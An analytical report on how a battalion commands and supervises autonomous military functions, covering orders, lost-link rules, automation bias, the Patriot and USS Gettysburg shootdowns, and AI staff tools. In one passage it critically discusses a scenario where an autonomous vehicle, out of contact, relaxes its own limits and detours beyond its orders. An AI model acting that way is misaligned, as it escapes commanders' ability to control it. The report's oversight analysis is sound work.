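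Commanders' beliefs can also keep them from using a machine that works. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, recall that in 1940 many French tanks were technically better than German ones. French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out an armoured offensive, so they prepared to use the tanks defensively.

**Shared understanding.** Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines. Nobody has measured, or even defined, the machine's understanding. Their "yes" therefore means that the machine has a usable model of the mission, its constraints and its purpose. The battalion can check this only indirectly, by asking what the machine would do in particular cases.

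**Intent.** The lieutenant whose road had flooded inferred from the purpose of her order that she should block another road. A current language model would probably make the same inference if it had the order and knew about the flood. Judging how far to depart from the order is harder, for instance if the other road runs through a neighbouring unit's area. An officer would normally call that unit first, but a machine will do so only if its orders or training cover the case.

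In the evacuation story, the commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation. Dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 percent, so the vehicle messages the commander to ask about it, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour on its own initiative, and the commander approves it afterwards.

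Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, of the kind expected from a human team. It may well have been best for the wounded soldier. But the order did not cover a lost link, and the vehicle relaxed its own limits when nobody could object. In the battalion's attack, a detour like that could take a supply vehicle into an area where the strike function is searching for trucks. The commander should decide beforehand which limits a machine may relax when it is out of contact. These could include a supply vehicle's journey time but should not include a munition's list of permitted targets.

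Both assessments give a "yes" for risk because machines can estimate risks and compare them with a threshold. But accepting a risk also means answering for the result, which only the commander can do. The estimate may also be poor. In the story, the vehicle offers three routes with different chances of detection, but in a real battle those chances depend on where the enemy has put its sensors, and the vehicle may not have that information.

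### An order for the strike function

The battalion's order to its ten loitering munitions could look like this. The details are invented.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop enemy vehicles from reaching the crossing, so that the battalion holds the far bank by dawn and the village stays unharmed |
| Area | The marked area on the far bank. Within 500 metres of the village, only the battalion commander may approve an attack |
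| Time | 2:00 to 4:00. Begin no attack after 4:00 |
| Permitted targets | Enemy military trucks and armoured vehicles that a reconnaissance aircraft has seen in the past two minutes and an officer has approved |
| Priority | Air defence comes first. Leave the airspace over the crossing when it fires, even if a target escapes |
| Lost contact | Attack nothing. After 60 seconds, leave by the return corridor and come down, disarmed, in the marked field |
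| New camouflage | A person must confirm each label from the picture before anyone approves an attack |

Officers and software use the purpose to decide what to prefer when the other lines leave a choice. If an enemy truck stops beside a house in the village, destroying it would serve one half of the purpose and defeat the other. The software should pass that case to the commander rather than weigh the two halves itself.

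The line on lost contact works only if other functions have a matching line. Otherwise the battalion's own air defenders could shoot down a munition on its way home, as Ukrainian crews did with the Switchblade. The air defenders therefore need to know where the return corridor is and when munitions may use it.

This line also applies if the link fails after an officer has approved an attack, even ten seconds before impact. "Attack nothing" means that the approval lapses and the munition turns away. The commander may want the attack to continue when the target is far from any civilians, but then has to put that in the order, because the software will otherwise follow whatever default its manufacturer chose.

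Setting priorities requires a view of the whole force. A single ranking of eight functions determines which takes priority in each of the 28 possible pairs, but it will get some pairs wrong. Air defence might rank above the relay for most of the night, but not while the relay is carrying an order to call off a strike. A ranking with two or three written exceptions is easier to remember than 28 separate rules.

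### One phrase that two functions follow differently

Suppose the commander adds the order "Protect the crossing" for all functions. The jamming function follows it by filling the radio spectrum around the bridge with noise, which keeps enemy drones away. The relay function follows it by keeping the soldiers' radio links open there. The noise weakens the links, so the relay aircraft move closer and transmit more strongly. The jammers then detect stronger signals near the bridge and add more noise.

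Two human officers would probably notice the conflict within a minute and call each other. The functions need an order that resolves it in advance: "From 2:00 to 3:00, keep the two command frequencies open at the bridge and jam the others. If you cannot do both, keep the command frequencies open." To give this order, the commander has to accept that some enemy drones may get through, a decision the vague phrase had made it possible to avoid.

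The description of a target can cause the same trouble. American policy allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the policy allows the drones to search for them one by one.

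After 20 minutes, a tank travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started. That area covers about 314 square kilometres and may also contain other tanks that no one approved as targets. The order could avoid this problem by allowing the drones to attack only tanks that an aircraft has tracked without a break, and requiring them to request permission again for any others.

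A staff can look for such phrases before the attack. Subordinates commonly repeat orders back, as the vehicle in the evacuation story does, which shows that the words arrived. To find out how each function will apply the order, the staff can run all the functions through the same few simulated cases, such as an enemy drone over the bridge while the command link is failing, and look for conflicting responses.

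### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon is paying companies to make this kind of tasking much easier. In January 2026 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a contest offering up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The software should take a commander's intent by voice, text or touch and turn it into coordinated action by many kinds of vehicles (Jamison, 2026, *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*).

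The Pentagon's drone swarm competition runs in rounds that become harder, and a company that fails one is out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report from February, companies begin with software alone and then use real vehicles. Later rounds add sharing information about targets and eventually cover everything from "launch to termination".

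In November the department announced it was moving forward with the orchestrator, ExecutiveGov reports. Evaluators had tested the entries live and assessed whether each reduced the operator's workload and could work with different kinds of vehicle. The department will publish the results only when the contest ends, so outsiders can't yet tell how many vehicles one person directed, for how long, or how often the software misinterpreted orders.

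Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group when the contest opened, wants commanders to direct machines "through plain language" instead of menus and programming, stating the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. This would also spare officers with mixed fleets the burden of learning a separate control system for each manufacturer's vehicles.

Giving orders by speech may raise fan-out only modestly, since entering the order is a small part of the interaction time. Suppose an officer needs 60 seconds to help a vehicle and spends 15 of them entering the order. If speech cuts those 15 seconds to five, the vehicle needs 50 seconds of help after every ten minutes alone, and fan-out rises from 11 to 13. Faster orders also don't help with problems the officer hasn't noticed.

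Plain language also hides choices that a menu makes visible. The Pentagon's sample command is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (a USV is an uncrewed boat). It doesn't specify whether the boats should leave now or finish their current tasks, whether "all" includes the one guarding a harbour, or what to do if there is a sandbank after four kilometres. A menu might require someone to fill in those details before continuing. Language software can fill them in by itself, and the officer may never learn there was a choice.

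People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology, which appears in at least two of the selected bids, would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. Some defence officials want to limit generative AI to translation and not let it control what the drones do. The distinction is fairly clear for an order like "5 kilometers east" but much less clear for "protect the crossing", because turning that phrase into instructions for jammers and relay aircraft requires deciding which of them takes priority. The translator therefore makes more of the commander's decision as orders become more like statements of intent.

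Errors would also spread further with an orchestrator. A mistake in a separate control system affects one type of vehicle, whereas an orchestrator that misreads a single sentence can send all 40 vehicles the wrong way. If the software misreads one order in a hundred and the battalion gives 60 orders an hour for five hours, about three orders will go wrong.

The software could reduce this risk by showing the officer the completed order before anything moves and marking any assumptions it made. An officer could check a routine movement at a glance and read a strike order line by line. These checks would use some of the time saved by speaking the order. Keeping both the spoken words and the translation would help investigators find out whether a person or the software had made a mistake.

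### Human control or human command

Much of the international debate about autonomous weapons has used the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that most versions share, none of which requires a person to steer the weapon. Operators need enough training and information to make good decisions. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to do so. The system has to be predictable and reliable, and someone has to be accountable for it from design to retirement.

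Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war require people to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. The case for human control is that if the situation changes after launch, a person who can still intervene can apply those rules to the new circumstances.

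Hepworth and colleagues instead propose "meaningful human command", in which the commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine works within them. They argue that continuous oversight needs a continuous link, which the enemy can attack, and that waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command and don't expect a general to watch every soldier.

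Devitt introduced the term in 2023 with a more specific idea. Devitt suggested "advance control directives", in which a commander sets out beforehand which bounded actions a system may take in a range of situations, much as a patient's advance care directive sets out which treatments they want if they later become unable to speak. Hepworth and colleagues would instead let the machine work out its own actions from the commander's intent, and even divide its task and pass the pieces to other machines. Devitt's version is easier to test because a tester can go through the listed situations, but it gives less help when something happens that is not on the list.

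The argument for command is weakest where it compares machines with human subordinates. A general can leave soldiers unwatched partly because they can ask what an order means, refuse an unlawful one, and face trial for what they do. A machine can at best ask for clarification in some cases. Responsibility may therefore be traced to a commander who gave a reasonable order and could not have foreseen the result. If several machines have divided the task among themselves, it will be even harder to establish what the commander should have foreseen.

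The case for control also has a weakness, because an officer who can't see a problem in time can't use a veto to stop it. When jamming cuts the link, the officer can't veto anything, and only the limits in the order still apply. The next section covers whether vetoes work in practice.

Both camps want tested machines, trained people and clear accountability, but they disagree about whether limits that a commander sets beforehand can replace the ability to step in. Such limits are probably enough on their own for the battalion's supply vehicles, because a bad route rarely kills anyone. For munitions near a village, they are enough only if they become tighter when contact is lost, as they do in the strike order. In the evacuation story, by contrast, the vehicle gains freedom when the link fails.

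### What the rules require as of December 2026

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible term because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the phrase means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they must control it manually. The policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

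Some requirements are more concrete and resemble lines in the battalion's order. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. If machine learning or anything else changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. Certain weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

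The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It would cover the battalion's munitions and air-defence vehicles, but not its relay aircraft and supply vehicles. According to Just Security, it is also unclear where AI that plans and proposes actions would fit. Reviewing one weapon at a time can therefore miss a harmful combination that begins with a relay aircraft or a planning function.

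A White House memorandum set a September deadline for updating these 2023 requirements and ordered yearly reviews after that. No replacement appears to have been published as of early December, but a new text may be in force without being public, so a commander should check before relying on the old one. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, NDTV reports.

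Congress may put more detail into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that, if Congress passes it, would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The bill would also set up a central record of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

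Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's principles for responsible AI. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of them said the project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most of the ten had at least begun to apply the principles, and some were at an early stage.

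The UN talks in Geneva have not yet produced a treaty. On 21 November 2026 the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

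The experts had already agreed on some elements of a possible instrument. They have also replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which accommodates both camps. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, with restrictions on the rest.

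Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, but it doesn't specify how far from a village a munition must stay or how old a sighting may be. The commander has to set those limits in the order.

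## Monitoring autonomous functions during a battle and stepping in

Once the attack begins, the battalion's three officers answer requests from the strike and planning functions. They also watch the four functions over which they hold only a veto: reconnaissance, jamming, air defence and resupply. A request stays on the screen until an officer answers it, but nothing alerts them when a veto is needed.

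### What a supervisor needs

To step in, an officer needs to understand what each function is doing and will do next, and needs a sign that something is wrong, the authority to change what the function is doing, a working link to it and enough time. Richard and colleagues add that the officer must know where the function stops being reliable, because otherwise the officer can mistake an error for normal operation.

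Psychologists define *situation awareness* as knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An officer can have only part of it. She may see a munition turn north, for example, without realising that it has lost its satellite signal or that a village lies ahead.

The intervention window runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment when anyone can prevent it. Suppose an officer is monitoring a munition that turns towards a village 1,500 metres away. It flies at 30 metres a second, so the window is 50 seconds. She needs 15 seconds to notice the turn, 15 to work out what it means and 10 to decide, and her order takes another 5 to reach the munition and have an effect. That totals 45 seconds, so she will be too late if she has just begun a 20-second check of something else. If the munition flew twice as fast, the window would be 25 seconds, and she would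 be too late even if she were watching.

In research on remote supervision, Richard and colleagues report that the time available is consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over from a machine, often more important than their experience.

A good alarm can help operators notice a fault sooner without helping them find its cause. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) asked five experienced military drone operators to check the health of five simulated aircraft at once. With a paper checklist, the operators needed about five minutes per aircraft and noticed most faults late. The researchers then showed all the aircraft together and marked each reading as normal, borderline or faulty. The operators now noticed most faults within about five seconds, but they got no better at finding the cause, which had taken 13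 minutes on average. The sample was small, but the gap between the time needed to notice a fault and the time needed to understand it was very large.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that as a machine becomes more reliable, the cases it leaves to people become rarer and harder, and people get less practice at handling them. Suppose an officer used to judge 20 doubtful targets a night and software now settles 19 of them. The one left for her is probably the hardest, and she gets only a twentieth of the practice she used to.

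She also has to stay alert while nothing happens. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, had people supervise a simulated network of uncrewed vehicles on a long mission that software mostly ran. They were distracted most of the time, and their attention declined as the hours passed. Even so, some performed better than people in a busier experiment, though others performed worse. Participants also did more than the mission required. The more active ones were better at searching for and destroying targets, but their activity hindered the software's tracking. It is therefore doubtful that keeping a bored officer busy would solve the problem.

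A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments on how automation affects human performance. According to a summary by Richard and colleagues, it found that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but also lowers situation awareness and makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the failures do. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, the automation fails badly in ten. With moderate automation, the crew makes 30 routine errors and misses two of the ten failures. With high automation, it makes ten routine errors and misses six failures. High automation halves the number of mistakes, from 32 to 16. But if a missed failure does as much harm as ten routine errors, high automation does more harm overall, equivalent to 70 routine errors instead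 of 50. High automation could therefore suit resupply, where most failures cause delay, but still be wrong for munitions near the village.

### Automation bias and routine approval

People also tend to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, which researchers call automation bias. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which software helped people diagnose faults while they also answered messages. The software improved their performance at both tasks, but about half of the participants followed it when its diagnosis was wrong. Those with the most automation also did worse when they had to return to manual work.

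Time pressure adds to the problem. In another study that Chen and colleagues cite, airline pilots in a hurry decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the information they had.

Approval can become a habit in the same way. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when officers stop looking closely, so a high rate could have either cause. If 98 of every 100 requests are sound, an officer who approves every request without reading it will be right 98 percent of the time. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject a request, and why. During exercises, the battalion could also plant, say, five bad requests among 100 and count how many the officers catch.

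In the evidence that Richard and colleagues review, displays that explain the machine's reasoning tend to improve situation awareness and help people judge when to use the automation, but some demand more mental effort, and their effects vary between tasks. Explanations can even increase over-reliance if they are tiring to read or merely make the machine's answer sound more plausible.

Suppose the reconnaissance function labels a tractor as a military truck and lists its reasons: large wheels, a canvas cover and movement towards the bridge. Either vehicle could fit that description, so the officer would benefit more from knowing how old the picture is and what it does not show, such as the front of the vehicle.

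### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot needs the crew's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot intercepts targets at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

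On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as a British Tornado jet descended towards its base. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The software's criteria were so broad that a descending jet met them, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

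The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its own crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the airspace. The battery's crew fired, killing both British airmen.

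The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. The crew could not know that, and waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

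After this loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready again. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

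The precaution therefore meant that, with the software on automatic, an ordinary order to bring the launchers from standby to "ready" amounted to an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered that hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged the F/A-18. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

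Army culture taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. According to Hawley's 2007 review, tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. Their training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootdowns and other military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software.

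The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot was poorly matched to the war in Iraq. A largely automatic system makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles among 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. If the software had misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been false, even though it would have classified 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly.

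Automation also worked well in the same war. The board judged that Patriot had definitely stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. Hawley himself supports a high degree of automation when many missiles arrive at once, because people checking every shot could be overwhelmed.

After the second loss, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so Hawley thought this took Patriot out of the fight. The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Britain's inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot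 training was not much longer than before and that crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. He also wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Given the board's ratio, the battalion might change the air-defence function's mode during the night. Relying on operators to veto shots is reasonable while most of the traffic over the river is enemy drones. Around 4:00, when surviving munitions return through the corridor, most of the traffic may be friendly. Air defence there could then be switched to require approval for each shot, provided everyone knows which mode it is in and what "ready" means in that mode.

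### The USS Gettysburg and cases from 2026

In the most thoroughly documented recent case, a person decided to fire. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed just behind the second jet. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025.

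Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. People aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working either, and that those on watch did not know it. The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile like those the Houthis had been firing at the fleet.

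Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed the captain most, but also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the group and that its crew had not challenged the decision forcefully enough. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

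Human approval did not prevent the mistake because the captain's picture of the battle was wrong. There was also little time to intervene afterwards. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer responsible did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, and the ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. Other ships had the same IFF problem, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system, according to The War Zone.

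Two apparent friendly-fire incidents in 2026 so far provide little evidence about automation. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). A Wall Street Journal report said a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles (cited in Israel National News, *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*). On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation continues.

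### Twelve requests a minute

Suppose that at the height of the battalion's attack, the strike and planning functions send 12 requests a minute, and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one. Each officer can clear three a minute, so the three officers clear nine. The backlog grows by three requests a minute and reaches 30 after ten minutes.

The newest request then waits 30/9 minutes, or three minutes and 20 seconds. By then a strike request has expired, because the order permits attacks only on targets that an aircraft has seen in the past two minutes. If the officers take requests in the order they arrive, strike requests start to expire in the queue after about five minutes. Even if requests slow to four a minute after the tenth minute, the officers need another six minutes to clear the backlog.

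The officers can keep up by spending 15 seconds on each request instead of 20. This is probably what would happen if nobody planned for the rush, but it would be better to spend less time on some requests than on others. If two of the 12 requests are strikes, the officers can spend the full 20 seconds on each strike and still have 14 seconds for each of the other ten requests.

Replacing approval with a veto would clear the queue, but the officers could not check any more actions than before. If every action goes ahead after 30 seconds unless someone objects, the officers still check nine a minute, and the other three go ahead unchecked. Over ten minutes, about 30 actions would go ahead unchecked instead of 30 requests building up in the queue.

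This leaves no time to watch the other functions. The three officers can clear only 6.3 requests a minute if they stay within the 70 percent limit on busy time. The table compares what it would take to stay near this level.

| Remedy | What the battalion would need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Combine or drop half of them, for example by asking once about three trucks travelling together | One of the three may be an ambulance |
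| More staff | Six officers instead of three | They have to be trained and present before the rush, and must coordinate |
| Narrower limits | Rule out the actions behind half of the requests | The functions miss opportunities, and some enemy vehicles get through |
| Automatic pauses | Let the functions make new requests only about half the time | The enemy can cause a pause by sending decoys |

Adding officers does not always help in proportion to their number. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one person controlling the same number of vehicles. But when tasks were similar or areas overlapped, one person had an advantage because a team had to coordinate. If the battalion adds officers, it should therefore give them separate areas or kinds of request.

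For the planning function, the best first step is probably to combine requests, since many of its changes belong together. Narrower limits suit the strike function near the village, where missing a truck is better than rushing an approval. Both these limits and a pause rule need to be in the order before the attack.

A pause works best as a fallback. The battalion could have the planning function stop making new requests when nine are waiting. The queue reaches nine after three minutes, and this limit keeps the longest wait to about a minute. The rule has to state what each vehicle does during the pause and what ends it. The order that ends a pause can itself be dangerous, as the F/A-18 case shows. When requests resume, the software should discard the old ones and generate new ones from current information.

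Air defence cannot pause while enemy drones are approaching. If officers cannot keep up with it, they have to narrow the area it protects, keep friendly aircraft out of that area, or accept that it will act unchecked.

### When contact is lost

If the link is lost, a function that needs approval stops acting, unless it already has permission or its software treats no reply as approval. But a function that acts unless vetoed keeps acting, and nobody can veto its actions any more. Jamming could therefore leave the battalion's air defence unsupervised without anyone having decided that it should be.

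The function then has to continue, return or stop. Each choice carries different risks for different functions.

| Function | If it continues | If it returns | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | It may attack a target after the situation has changed | It may look like an incoming enemy drone | It circles until its battery runs out, then comes down wherever it is |
| Jamming | It may keep blocking the link that headquarters is trying to restore | The crossing loses its cover | Enemy drones regain their radio links |
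| Air defence | It may fire at the battalion's own returning drones | The crossing is undefended on the way back and afterwards | Enemy drones get through |
| Resupply | It may drive into an area that the fighting has reached | Wounded soldiers wait longer, and the road may clog | It may block the bridge or fall into enemy hands |

Continuing makes most sense where old information is still good enough and an error would do little harm. A supply vehicle two minutes from its destination, for example, might as well finish the trip. Stopping is safest for a ground vehicle on a wide road, but an airborne drone needs a place to land. Returning is riskier than it seems because it sends machines through friendly airspace when nobody can vouch for them, as the loss of the Ukrainian Switchblade showed.

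The choices also have to work together. If jamming cuts off all 40 vehicles and they all return at once, they may crowd the same corridor. The battalion could give each group its own route and a different delay. It could also have its jammers stop transmitting for ten seconds in every minute after losing contact, in case their own signals are the cause.

Links often fail only in part. Headquarters may still receive a munition's position after the munition has stopped receiving orders, so an officer may believe a veto has worked when it never arrived. The display should show the veto as pending until the munition confirms it. In the reverse case, the munition receives orders but its reports do not reach headquarters, and its last known position stays on the screen as if it were current. The display could show the age of every report and turn an icon grey after ten seconds without one. The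 Gettysburg's crew and the Tornado's airmen both trusted identification equipment that had failed without their knowledge.

Restoring contact also creates a hazard, because delayed messages may arrive together. An attack that an officer approved at 2:10 could reach a munition at 2:14, after civilians have entered the road. Every approval therefore needs an expiry time that the munition can check against its own clock, without a link.

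## Using AI in the headquarters to manage the load

Besides answering requests and watching for trouble, the battalion's three officers keep the map up to date, make new plans when the old ones fail and give the vehicles new tasks. AI can do some of this work in seconds, but somebody then has to check the result. The software may therefore reduce the C2 burden or only shift it from doing the work to checking it.

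### The staff's work, step by step

*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) describes an order as the end of a process in which leaders gather information, organise resources and plan. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft reports at 1:40 that the bridge is damaged. The table shows how the report moves through the headquarters.

| Step | In the attack | What AI can do | What people still have to settle |
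|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | The report arrives | Search other feeds for related reports | Which sources to trust |
| Merge | Three reports mention a hole | Match them by place, time and picture | Whether there is one hole or three |
| Estimate | Supply vehicles may be too heavy | Predict which vehicles can cross | How much risk of a collapse to accept |
| Draft options | Repair the bridge, use a ford or wait | Write each option with timings | Whether an option is missing |
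| Choose | The ford is quicker but close to the village | Score the options | How to weigh speed against the village's safety |
| Assign | Six supply vehicles need new routes | Turn the plan into tasks | Whether the tasks match the decision |
| Track | One vehicle is late | Compare progress with the plan | When to change the plan |

Some of the delay comes from people passing information to one another. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, argues that pairing AI with a commander reduces the time spent on both analysis and this communication.

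### Agent Network

The Pentagon's main project of this kind is Agent Network, which covers battle management from campaign planning to execution. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy made it one of seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader and monthly reports to the deputy secretary, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

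The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, and every regional command was already using the company's Maven Smart System by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Agent Network's first uses are military decision-making and predicting targets. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that units are meant to share one network of agents instead of building their own tools.

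The department says the agents will give commanders options "within seconds" and will not select or strike targets autonomously. The agents will still influence commanders' decisions. As Richard and colleagues point out, software that chooses which sources to consult also determines what information a commander can reason with.

The announcement gives no measures, pass marks or dates for the promised testing, operational evaluation and oversight. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published any test results or account of how the commands have used the system. Defense One (2026) reported when the system launched that concerns persisted about the power and governance of such agents.

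### What the Air Force experiments measured

In a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, software developers and military crews work side by side. In DASH-2, held in 2025, seven teams built tools that match weapons to targets, and crews worked on problems with and without them. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

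The AI generated about 300 solutions per problem. One officer would need 100 hours to check 6,000 of them at a minute each. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 percent of the time, although a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* quotes a general as saying that the software was about 400 times faster than people but that not all its plans were viable.

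In September 2025, DASH-3 tested whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that software took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

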